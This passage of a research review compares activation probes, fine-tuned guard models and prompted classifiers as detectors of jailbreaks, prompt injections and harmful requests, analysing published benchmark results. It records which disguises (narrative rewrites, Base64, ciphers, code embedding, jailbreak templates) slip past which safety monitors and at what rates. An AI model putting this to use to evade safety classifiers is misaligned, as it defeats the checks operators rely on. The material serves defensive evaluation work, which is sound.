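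Part of the discrepancy could arise because the loss depends on the probabilities a detector assigns, not only on how it ranks prompts. Suppose one detector gives every harmful prompt a probability of 0.6 and every harmless prompt 0.4. It separates them perfectly, with a loss of 0.51. Another gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 95% of prompts and 0.1 on the rest. Its loss is only 0.12, but it ranks some harmless prompts above harmful ones. A cautious branch could therefore have a high loss and still rank prompts well. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their combined score also doesn't separate new disguises from familiar ones, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from generalising to new attacks.

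### SIREN: a trained classifier over many layers

ShieldHead and the head from Khatri and colleagues use only the last layer. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B and found that the middle layers did best, with an average F1 of about 79. Their detector, SIREN, combines information from all the layers without changing the model.

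SIREN first averages each layer's activations over the tokens and trains a linear probe on them, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. It then ranks the remaining weights by size and keeps the smallest set that makes up at least a chosen share of their total. If the weights were 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the share were 70%, it would keep the first two. Jiao and colleagues call the corresponding activations safety neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, a share of 60% kept 571 of 32,706 activations, and a share of 90% kept 4,214.

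SIREN then weights the layers by how well their probes did on validation data:

layer weight = (F1 of this layer − lowest F1) / (highest F1 − lowest F1)

Layers with scores of 70, 75 and 80 would get weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. SIREN multiplies each layer's selected activations by its weight, then joins them into one list and passes it to a small network that classifies the text. Jiao and colleagues compared this weighting with equal weights on two models, and it raised the average F1 by 1.3 points on both.

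They tested SIREN against guard models built from the same general-purpose models. On Llama-3.1-8B it averaged an F1 of 86.3 across seven benchmarks, against 77.0 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Qwen3Guard-4B was a stronger opponent:

| Benchmark | SIREN on Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard-4B |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.2 | 78.3 |
| Aegis | 82.9 | 78.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.4 | 82.5 |
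| WildGuard | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| SafeRLHF | 93.2 | 89.2 |
| BeaverTails | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| Average | 86.7 | 83.4 |

SIREN had trained on examples from all seven datasets, so these averages don't show how well it detects unseen attacks. The test prompts were new but came from familiar sources, which is the mildest kind of novelty. Even so, Qwen3Guard scored higher on ToxicChat and on WildGuard, which was built partly to test jailbreak detection.

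More than half of SIREN's total lead over Qwen3Guard comes from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation. On the other six, the lead averages 1.7 points. SIREN's training data included 1,344 of OpenAI Moderation's 1,680 prompts, which are labelled under a comparatively permissive policy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that the 4-billion-parameter guard's F1 for harmful prompts on this dataset rises from 68.3 to 80.7 when the operator counts controversial texts as safe. A detector that has learned the dataset's policy can therefore score higher on it without being better at recognizing harm.

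Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the guard models' own layers. It averaged 87.6 on Qwen3Guard-4B and 87.1 on Llama Guard 3 8B, in each case about a point higher than on the corresponding general-purpose model. So most of SIREN's lead over the guards probably comes from training on the benchmarks and reading many layers at once, and the lead doesn't show that general-purpose models have better activations for this task.

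Think, a benchmark that SIREN did not train on, is a harder test. Alibaba's Qwen team built it by giving harmful prompts to models that write out their reasoning, then having people label the output. SIREN outscored the guards on text from all three reasoning models, and at the 8-billion-parameter size its lead averaged 11.2 F1 points. Reasoning text was new to SIREN, but the prompts came from the test portion of BeaverTails, and SIREN had trained on the training portion. The guard it was compared with at that size, Llama Guard 3 8B, is also weak on this benchmark, scoring 72.0 in the Qwen team's tests while Qwen3Guard-4B scored 84.0. This is good evidence that SIREN can handle a new kind of text, but Think doesn't test new jailbreak techniques.

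SIREN also caught more unsafe reasoning than Qwen3Guard-Stream when both judged unfinished traces. However, Jiao and colleagues ran this comparison only on traces that contain harm, so they could not measure false alarms.

### What is lost in isolation

A developer could also train the protected model to classify prompts as a second task. Cunningham and colleagues advise against this in the 2025 study because it could impair the model's other abilities, complicate its training and make the safeguard harder to patch. A branch, a head or a removable adapter avoids these problems because the developer can retrain it after a new attack without changing the model that users talk to.

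Like a probe, the detector still depends on the protected model's activations. A branch that retrains only the last layer shares all the layers below it, so an attacker only has to mislead those shared layers in a way the retrained layer doesn't correct. With a separate guard, the attacker needs text that works on both models. Cunningham and colleagues say that probes might be weaker under direct attack partly because they are integrated into the model being attacked. They didn't run such attacks, and Khatri and colleagues leave adversarial robustness to future work.

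Sharing layers is riskier when the protected model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads them also has nearly all of the single-layer classifier and can use them to search for prompts that shift the shared activations. A developer can make the multi-layer classifier somewhat more independent of the protected model by attaching it to a separate guard, as Jiao and colleagues did with Qwen3Guard, but running the second model takes additional compute.

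## Which catches more unseen jailbreaks in AI developers' own tests?

Neither kind of detector did better in every test. In a January 2026 study at Anthropic, a linear probe almost matched a fine-tuned guard model on attacks by people whose work wasn't used in training. In a Google DeepMind study from the same month, a probe caught more known jailbreaks than prompted classifiers did, but far fewer harmful requests rewritten as stories. A third study, from April 2026, is the only one of the three to compare a probe with a guard fine-tuned from the same model.

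### Anthropic's probe against two guard models

Cunningham and colleagues compared their all-layer linear probe, applied to Claude Sonnet 4's activations, with two exchange classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third the size of Haiku. They tested the detectors on about 7,000 weapons-related red-team attempts, which they also used to test the probe's settings. The training data contained nothing from these red-teamers. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

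The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, or roughly 100 of the 7,000 exchanges. The probe beat the smaller guard and came close to the larger one. If the exchanges were independent, chance could move the probe's rate by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. Exchanges by the same red-teamer probably resemble each other, which would make the real uncertainty larger. A narrow gap between the probe and the Haiku guard is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

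Probes did worse in Anthropic's 2025 study, where a guard model using 9% as much compute as the protected model outperformed the best probe. The newer probe reads every layer and was trained with the weighted loss, which may explain the improvement. But the two results are hard to compare because the 2026 paper doesn't give the sizes of Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

The probe learned from labels supplied by a guard built from a larger model than either guard it was tested against. These labels could have helped the probe, since a probability of 0.6 carries more information about a borderline case than a plain "harmful" does, but the probe could also have learned the guard's mistakes. A developer who followed this recipe would have to build a large guard before training the probe. Cunningham and colleagues say that labels taken straight from the synthetic data work about as well, but they give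 no figures. If they're right, the probe's result doesn't depend on copying a guard.

A more serious problem is that the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the guards did. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the detectors flagged WildChat conversations equally often, but most of those conversations have nothing to do with science. Had they used chemistry and biology questions instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and missed more attacks. They don't report how large the difference was, so the near-tie applies to general chat traffic and may not hold for a service used mainly by scientists.

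It's also unclear how new the attacks were. Holding out everything written by certain people guarantees that the prompts are new, but those people may have used techniques that the synthetic training data already covered. Cunningham and colleagues don't break the results down by attack family.

They also don't say which safeguards the red-teamers were trying to beat. In most of the red-teaming campaigns in their paper, guard models were the only safeguards. If the stored attacks came from campaigns like those, the red-teamers shaped them to get past guard models and never had to get past a probe, which would favour the probe. The conversations may also come from models other than Sonnet 4, since the safeguards in those campaigns protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. If so, the probe was reading Sonnet 4's activations on attacks that may not have worked on Sonnet 4.

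### At Google DeepMind, the winner changes with the attack

Kramár and colleagues' detectors are meant to catch requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detectors check only the prompt. Their training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and included no jailbreak templates.

Kramár and colleagues compared many probe designs and picked one for further experiments, which they call the selected probe. This nonlinear probe reads one layer in the middle of the model and passes each token's activations through a small two-layer network. It then gives every token a score and a weight, averages the scores in each run of ten tokens according to those weights, and takes the highest average. If two tokens score 4 and −2 and the first has three quarters of the weight, the average is 2.5, whereas equal weights would give 1. The probe computes ten sets of scores and weights,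 called heads, in parallel. The researchers trained it from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data.

It was compared with three general Gemini models (2.5 Flash Lite, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro), each instructed to judge whether a prompt was a request for a cyberattack.

Two of the test sets contain types of attack that were absent from training. For the first, Kramár and colleagues applied published jailbreak templates to their harmful test prompts. A template is a fixed transformation, such as adding an optimised string of characters to the end. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful prompt as a narrative containing the request. Rewriting can make a request less harmful, so the researchers count a narrative as a successful attack only if it gets past the detector and the model's answer is harmful enough. An automated grader compares that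 answer with one that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each detector missed and the share of harmless ones that it flagged.

| Detector | Plain attacks missed | Known templates missed | Narratives missed | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
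| Same design, highest single tokens | 8.1% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 11.4% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 0.7% | 25.5% |

The selected probe missed about a quarter as many known templates as Flash but twice as many narratives. The test set had 431 narratives, so chance could shift the result by about five points in either direction, far less than the 22-point gap between the two.

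Because of this reversal, either detector can have the lower average miss rate, depending on the mix of attacks. If nine in ten attacks used known templates and one in ten was a narrative, the selected probe would miss 6.4% of all attacks and Flash 9.9%. If the two kinds were equally common, the probe would miss 22.4% and Flash 14.7%. Flash misses fewer attacks once narratives make up more than about 22% of the total.

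Kramár and colleagues report results separately for the 17,108 template jailbreaks and 431 narratives in their test data. If they had pooled the two sets, the probe would have missed 3.4% of the jailbreaks and Flash 9.0%, which would have hidden the probe's biggest weakness. Operators can't count on a mix of attacks that favours the probe, because attackers switch to whatever works, and role-play and fiction are already popular with red-teamers.

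The probe also did worse on conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several messages. It missed 26.3% of them, compared with 13.5% for Flash and 20.9% for Pro. Its training set had only 41 such conversations, so more examples might help.

Kramár and colleagues also combine all the test sets, including some with very long prompts, into one weighted error. Flash has the lowest at 2.04%, followed by Pro at 2.21%, the selected probe at 2.64% and Flash Lite at 3.71%. These differences are too small to rank the detectors, and Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals also measure different things. A probe's interval shows how much the result could change if someone trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while a prompted model's interval shows only the effect of the limited number of test prompts.

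The paper also claims that the second probe in the table outperforms all the language models, but that probe's weighted error of 2.50% is worse than Flash's or Pro's.

### Does the reversal survive equal false alarm rates?

In the main results, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, more than twice Flash's rate and more than three times Pro's. Some of its lead on known templates could therefore come from being more likely to flag any prompt.

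In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds again with less weight on missed attacks. This allows a fairer comparison, because the selected probe and Pro then flagged almost the same share of ordinary coding prompts (0.21% and 0.20%). The probe missed 7.7% of known templates, so its lead over Pro shrank to three percentage points. But it missed 69.6% of narratives, about twice Pro's 33.9%.

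Another probe in the main results, which averages over the whole prompt with learned weights, flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, the same rate as Flash. It missed 2.4% of known templates and 43.4% of narratives, almost the same pattern as the selected probe. Unequal thresholds therefore don't explain the reversal, and for Pro they made it look smaller than it was.

The answer depends on which harmless prompts count. On harmless security questions, such as how a past breach worked, the selected probe raised fewer than half as many false alarms as Flash. An operator who cared mostly about users who ask such questions could lower the probe's threshold until its false-alarm rate matched Flash's, and so catch more narratives. Kramár and colleagues don't compare the two at matched rates on these questions.

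Flash Lite, a smaller model, flags 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, the same rate as the selected probe. The probe caught many more known templates than Flash Lite and about as many narratives, so there is no reversal in this comparison.

None of these language models is a guard model in the sense used here, because Kramár and colleagues gave each one a fixed instruction, written by coworkers, instead of fine-tuning it. They tried eight other instructions, and none reduced both misses and false alarms. A model prompted this way returns only a verdict, so there's no threshold to adjust. A guard fine-tuned on the same 3,175 examples might have learned the developer's idea of a cyberattack more precisely, or it might have lost some of the general reading ability that helped Flash with narratives. The study didn't test such a guard, so it is evidence about probes and prompted classifiers only.

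### Why did so many narratives get past the probe?

Two of the three detectors missed fewer harmful requests when those requests were wrapped in a known jailbreak template, perhaps because the template itself looks suspicious. The selected probe's miss rate fell from 8.6% on plain attacks to 2.4% on wrapped ones, and Pro's fell from 16.0% to 10.6%, while Flash's hardly changed. None of the harmless test sets contains harmless requests in the same templates, so a detector could flag every template regardless of its contents without raising its measured false-positive rate. In use, that detector would refuse harmless requests written in those templates.

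In a narrative, the detector has to identify a character's problem as a request for an attack, without any such wrapping to reveal it.

This study uses Gemini 2.5 Flash both as the protected model, whose activations the probe reads, and as one of the prompted classifiers. When asked directly, the model caught about 79% of the narratives, while the selected probe caught about 58%. The probe's extra misses therefore can't all be due to the model failing to understand the narratives. Either the middle layer doesn't contain the judgment when the model hasn't been asked for it, or the probe failed to extract it.

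The second row of the table supports the latter explanation. That probe has the same design and training as the selected one, but when it runs, each head takes its single highest-scoring token instead of the best average over ten tokens. It missed 23.0% of narratives, almost as few as Flash, and still beat Flash on known templates. A story may state its harmful request in a few words, which an average over ten tokens would dilute. Kramár and colleagues don't test this explanation. They preferred the averaging version because the single-token version's results varied much more between training runs. The single-token version also nearly doubled the false alarms on harmless security questions.

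A cruder probe, linear with a running average, missed 14.2% of narratives and 3.0% of known templates, both lower than Flash's miss rates. But it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-message conversations about security, so a low miss rate can be misleading on its own.

The plain linear probe, which averages all tokens equally, did badly on almost everything. This is consistent with Anthropic's good result with a linear probe, because that probe read all layers and was trained with a method designed for the task. Kramár and colleagues also say their training setup suited larger probes. In a separate experiment on other tasks, their linear probe did much worse than a standard logistic regression, which is the same kind of classifier trained differently.

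The way the narratives were written could have biased the narrative test. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to improve the prompt Gemini 2.5 Pro used to write them. The search rewarded narratives that got past a detector and obtained a harmful answer, and it raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. The researchers don't say which detector they used. If it was a probe, the narratives were partly tuned against probes, which made the test easier for Flash.

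### A guard fine-tuned from the same model

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison between a probe and a fine-tuned guard built on the same model. Two researchers who led Anthropic's January study also worked on this one. The paper uses small open models, which makes the comparison more equal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the guard is the whole model with LoRA adapters in every layer, and the probe is one linear layer applied to the unmodified model's activations.

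He et al. designed their probe to fix the problem with harmless science requests. They argue that Anthropic's training method allows a few alarming words to determine the classification. Their probe still averages scores over 16-token windows, but during training it scores the whole exchange as the mean of the eight highest-scoring windows. They also penalise the probe when its scores fluctuate within a harmless example.

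However, the eight windows overlap, so they can all cover the same passage. One token scoring 50 among tokens scoring −2 raises the average in each of sixteen successive windows to 1.25, so the top eight are all positive. The rule reduces the influence of brief spikes but doesn't guarantee several separate pieces of evidence.

They score detectors by the same log-scale area under the curve as Anthropic's 2025 study. A perfect detector scores 100 on this measure, and random guessing scores about 2. On Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

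| Test | Probe | Fine-tuned guard |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Chemical weapons | 76.3 | 66.4 |
| General high-stakes conversations | 66.5 | 74.0 |

The probe tied on biology, won on chemistry and lost on the general set. The general set covers high-stakes conversations, such as medical or legal ones, and isn't a jailbreak test. Its texts are also short, at around 300 tokens compared with 3,000 for the weapons data, so a probe that looks for sustained evidence has less text to use.

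The probe's win on chemistry is the most relevant to unseen attacks, because a language model wrote all the training examples and the test attacks came from human red-teamers. But the size of the lead is uncertain for two reasons. First, He et al. chose which activations to read separately for each domain, and the published comparison of these options uses the test data. Each layer of a language model computes two intermediate results and adds them to a running total, and most probes read that total. For chemistry, reading one of the intermediate results instead raised the score on Llama by 12 points, about as much as the probe's whole lead. Second, the paper gives two scores for what seems to be the same probe on the same chemistry tests, 76.3 in the comparison with the guard and 81.7 elsewhere.

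Changing the harmless examples made a far larger difference. With the same probe and the same chemical attacks, the score was 99.9 against harmless exam questions from a standard benchmark, 87.6 against random WildChat conversations and 68.0 against harmless chemistry questions from WildChat. A developer could report any of these scores as the probe's ability to detect chemical weapons requests.

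The biology results show the same effect on the attacks that Anthropic used in January. One of the two biology test sets combines those roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges with harmless WildChat conversations, and the probe on Llama scored 96.0 on it. The probe scored 68.3 on the other set, an internal collection in which the harmless conversations are also about biology. Google DeepMind's selected design, which He and colleagues rebuilt for Llama, scored 93.4 on the first set and 19.6 on the second.

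Most of the improvement over Anthropic's training method also comes from the harder set. On Qwen3-8B, another open model, the new method raised the score from 86.7 to 94.1 against WildChat, and from about 35 (implied by the reported average) to 66.9 against harmless biology. On Llama, He et al. report an overall detection gain of 35.55%, which appears to mean percentage points, at a 1% false alarm rate. The larger gains on the harder set suggest that the January test, which set its thresholds on WildChat, left out the conditions where Anthropic's probe was weakest.

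Alarming words can also mislead fine-tuned guards. He et al. generated 448 harmless prompts around 64 terms from biological weapons policy, in settings such as crossword clues, translations and questions about word origins. Every probe scored lower on these than on the ordinary biology tests, and the fine-tuned guard's score fell by a similar amount. In a similar example, a novelist wanted believable names for fictional diseases and suggested "Neo-Ebola". Anthropic's version of the probe flagged the request, but the new version did not. Both versions still had trouble with long technical conversations, and most of the probes flagged players asking for tips on a game about spreading a plague.

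On the chemistry tests, the probe's score also rose with the size of the protected model, from 76.2 on Qwen3-8B to 79.0 on the 14-billion-parameter version and 80.5 on the 32-billion-parameter version. Anthropic's probe may therefore have done well partly because it used Sonnet 4, a larger model than the two detectors it was compared with used.

### Requests written in cipher

He and colleagues also tested the main argument for probes, that they can detect a disguised request once the protected model can read it. They encoded harmful and harmless requests in five ciphers that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't read, such as one that turns "hello" into 104_101_108_108_111. Their probe, trained on ordinary text, had an AUROC between 61% and 64%, not far above chance. They then fine-tuned the model to read and write each cipher, without retraining the probe. The probe's AUROC rose to between 97% and 99%,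 close to the 99.9% it reached on plain text.

The probe's early failure is a limited concern, because a model that can't read a request can't give a useful answer to it. The probe worked as soon as the model could read the cipher. A separate guard model would have to learn the cipher itself, although He and colleagues didn't test one on the encoded text. They also report only AUROC here, which is a poor measure of performance at the very low false alarm rates an operator needs, and none of their attackers could adapt an attack to the probe.

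This strongly supports the argument for requests disguised by a cipher, but the Gemini narratives show its limit. A cipher changes only the spelling of a request, so the decoded version is the kind of plain request used to train the probe. When a narrative changes what the request says, the protected model may understand it but still represent it in a way that a probe trained on plain requests has never learned to recognise.

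## Which catches more on public attack collections left out of training?

Researchers outside the big AI companies mostly have to use public collections of attacks and open models. In their most direct comparison, a linear probe caught almost twice as many jailbreaks as Meta's Llama Guard 3 at the same false alarm rate, but far fewer plainly worded harmful requests. When false alarms had to be very rare, a small text classifier built to spot jailbreaks beat the probe.

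### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin tested the same kind of probe in two ways. For ordinary cross-validation, Fomin pooled the prompts from all 18 datasets and split them at random into five parts. Each part was used once to test a probe trained on the other four, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an AUROC of 0.996.

The stricter test leaves out one whole dataset at a time. It uses 17 probes because one very small dataset is counted as part of a similar, larger one. When the scores from all 17 were pooled, AUROC fell to the 0.912 given earlier. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points and was largest for the two smallest models.

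Pooling may exaggerate the drop, because a score of 0.3 from one probe may not be equivalent to 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Fomin couldn't average the AUROC of each dataset instead, because 11 of the 17 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On one collection with both kinds of prompt, it was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it hadn't. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

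It's hard to predict which collections a probe will do poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench are both mostly plain harmful requests, yet the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. It also caught 98.9% of a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

The choice of token also matters. When Fomin read the activations just before the model's answer instead of at the end of the user's message, detection on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65%, but detection of attacks hidden in e-mails fell from 71% to 29%.

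Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving more weight to prompts from small datasets. They changed accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points. The largest drop came from removing the activation patterns that best identify a prompt's dataset, which suggests that some of those patterns also help identify attacks.

### The probe against Llama Guard

In Fomin's main comparison, the probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and Llama Guard 3 caught 28.9%. The guard caught more of the plain harmful requests, 97.4% against the probe's 64.7%. The probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts and the guard flagged 3.0%.

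An appendix reports results with the probe's threshold set to match each competitor's false alarm rate exactly. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught. Indirect injections are instructions hidden in material that the model reads, and password attacks are attempts to make a chatbot reveal a secret.

| False alarm rate | Detector | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password attacks |
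|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Matching the rates hardly changes the comparison with Llama Guard. Each detector does well on what it was trained to find. Most of the malicious prompts in the probe's training data were injections, jailbreaks and password attacks. Only about 900 of roughly 49,000 were plain harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Fomin excluded each of these two datasets from training when testing on it, which left even fewer such requests to train on.

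Meta trained Llama Guard to recognize harmful content. A user who tries to trick a chatbot into revealing a password may not be asking for anything on the guard's list of hazards, but the benchmark still counts a "safe" verdict as a miss.

The result is therefore better evidence about training data than about activations versus text. Fomin could keep a dataset out of the probe's training but couldn't control what Meta trained Llama Guard on, and didn't train a guard on the same 18 datasets. The jailbreak figures also come from only two collections, WildJailbreak and a multilingual set of about 1,000 prompts. A 27-point lead across some 3,000 jailbreaks isn't sampling error, but another collection could give a different result.

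The prompted classifier in the table is a better test of what the probe adds, because it is the same model whose activations the probe uses. Asking Llama-3.1-8B whether a prompt was safe caught almost as many jailbreaks as the probe, and many more plain harmful requests. The probe did much better on indirect injections, but the classifier's results there depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a separate test, four versions of the question caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections. The version that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

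At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe. Of the rates reported, this is the closest to real use, since Anthropic sets its thresholds at 0.1%. Prompt Guard has only 86 million parameters, but it was built to detect this kind of attack. Fomin writes in the introduction that the probe beats Prompt Guard on indirect attacks at matched false alarm rates, but in the appendix the probe catches 20.5% of them and Prompt Guard 37.3%.

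The probe might do better at strict thresholds with more suitable training data. At the default threshold of 0.5, over 60% of its false alarms came from one harmless dataset, a collection of Enron business e-mails. When that dataset was held out, the e-mails left in training came mainly from attack collections, so the probe may have learned to treat e-mail itself as suspicious. Adding ordinary e-mails to the training data could fix this. However, none of the five datasets used to measure false alarms was built from harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. Including such requests might have raised the false alarm rates of both the probe and Prompt Guard.

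Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor. The datasets are public and Fomin has released the code, so others can check the figures.

### How guards do on unseen attacks

Fomin's low score for Llama Guard on jailbreaks is consistent with a smaller experiment. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 unsafe prompts with each of three attack techniques. Because the underlying requests stayed the same, any change in detection comes from the technique. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of the original prompts. It caught 50% when a role-play template split the request into fragments, 20% when the request was embedded in computer code and 12% when it was written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

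With 100 prompts per technique, each figure could be off by up to ten points, but the drops are larger than that. Yang and colleagues treat the techniques as unseen because guards usually train on ordinary language, although they don't have a list of Llama Guard's training prompts. They didn't include harmless prompts in this experiment, so it doesn't measure false alarm rates.

In Young's test of ten guards, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell by 57 points on newly written prompts. On average, the ten guards let through 87% of harmful requests framed as business, 74% of those framed as research, and 46% of jailbreaks collected from real use. They let through 8% to 24% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a widely used public benchmark, depending on the category.

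Some of the new prompts would be hard for anyone to judge. In one, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. An honest employee might send the same message, so a guard that lets it through hasn't clearly made a mistake.

Young suggests that operators who expect new attacks might prefer Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, whose accuracy fell least on new prompts. But each guard wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts. Because nearly all the new prompts were harmful, a guard that flags too much would lose little accuracy on them.

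Young also found that two of the guards sometimes started answering the prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that a probe can't have. This happened in 13.6% of responses for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. An operator wouldn't normally show a guard's output to users, but would still have no verdict in these cases.

### General models against specialized detectors

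A prompted classifier might cope better with new attacks because it hasn't learned to look for old ones. Mariaccia and colleagues tested this idea in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) with BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. In early 2025, they gave general models such as Claude 3.5 and Grok 2 a one-line instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, and these models outscored the specialized products on the market.

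One of those products, LLM Guard, did well against elaborate jailbreaks but caught none of the requests in Base64. Some of the products missed direct questions about building a bomb, yet flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template. These detectors had learned to recognize jailbreak formats rather than harmful requests.

The general models scored higher even though the benchmark's scoring favours jailbreak-specific detectors. Half the score depends on avoiding false alarms on plain harmless prompts, a quarter on catching jailbreaks and a quarter on catching plain harmful requests. A detector that flagged every jailbreak template and nothing else would get 75 out of 100, because harmless requests in jailbreak templates don't count.

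This isn't strong evidence against guard models. Mariaccia and colleagues tested Llama Guard only on plain prompts, where it did worse than the general models, and they couldn't get access to Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. They criticize small, narrow detectors, and in their conclusion they recommend building detectors on strong general models. They name constitutional classifiers, which are fine-tuned language models, as one way to do this.

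*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark with newer models, tested 33 systems and this time counted harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers as harmless. The dedicated jailbreak detectors had a median false alarm rate of 50.4% on such requests, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%.

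A larger or newer general model didn't reliably catch more. GPT-5.4 caught fewer jailbreaks than GPT-5.2 (86.4% against 90.5%), though it also raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2, which flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. Dedicated detectors and general models both did poorly on requests drawn as pictures made of text characters, with median detection rates of 43.1% and 10.1% respectively. The two detectors that caught these requests also flagged most of the harmless ones.

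Prompt injection gave the opposite result. PIGuard, a dedicated detector, caught 92.1% of injections with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues prompted the general models to look for harm, and an injected instruction isn't always harmful in itself. They acknowledge that a different prompt might narrow the gap.

The benchmark also includes recent guard models, but Waibl and colleagues ran each specialized system only on its main task, so they did not test these models on jailbreaks. On plain prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. It did as well as the best general models and was several times faster. The benchmark does not test whether its false alarm rate would stay low on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers.

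### Do probes recognize harm or only familiar wording?

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, made an early case for probes over text classifiers. It claims that probes are competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and generalization, and that they hold up better against attackers. It also claims that the two kinds of detector make unrelated errors.

Later work makes the first claim look less reassuring. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on at most 500 prompts from one malicious set and 500 from one harmless set. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets. But a probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained on the ForbiddenQuestions set caught only 15.2% of AdvBench and 7.5% of HarmBench. A probe with the same training on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama caught less than 1% of either.

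A probe that was guessing at random would probably be wrong less consistently. This probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions, though Wang and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Its harmless examples were instructions from Alpaca, while its malicious examples were questions. Many AdvBench prompts are instructions, so a probe that relied on this difference would label them harmless.

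Fomin's results suggest that more varied training helps only up to a point. A probe on the same model caught 90.8% of AdvBench after training on 16 other datasets. But when both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out of training, accuracy on the two together was only 44.6%, the figure given earlier for plain harmful requests. Much of the probe's success on one collection of plain harmful requests seems to have come from training on another.

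Wang and colleagues also tested for false alarms. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with innocent ones, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on other prompts from the same malicious datasets flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly.

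The probes were also sensitive to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. A probe that detects close resemblance to its malicious training examples would flag harmless prompts with familiar wording and miss harmful ones without it.

The problem may lie more in the training data than in the use of activations. These probes were trained without harmless prompts written in the style of harmful ones. The Qwen team wrote matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts for Qwen3Guard to avoid this problem, and Anthropic disguised harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Wang and colleagues tried using other layers and replacing the original classifier with a small neural network. Neither change solved the problem, but they didn't try adding matched pairs to the training data.

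When Wang and colleagues prompted Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to judge the requests directly, the models labeled at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as harmful and almost none of the harmless ones from Alpaca and Dolly. As with the Gemini narratives, a probe can miss a harmful request that the model itself labels correctly when prompted.

### Do text classifiers avoid the same fault?

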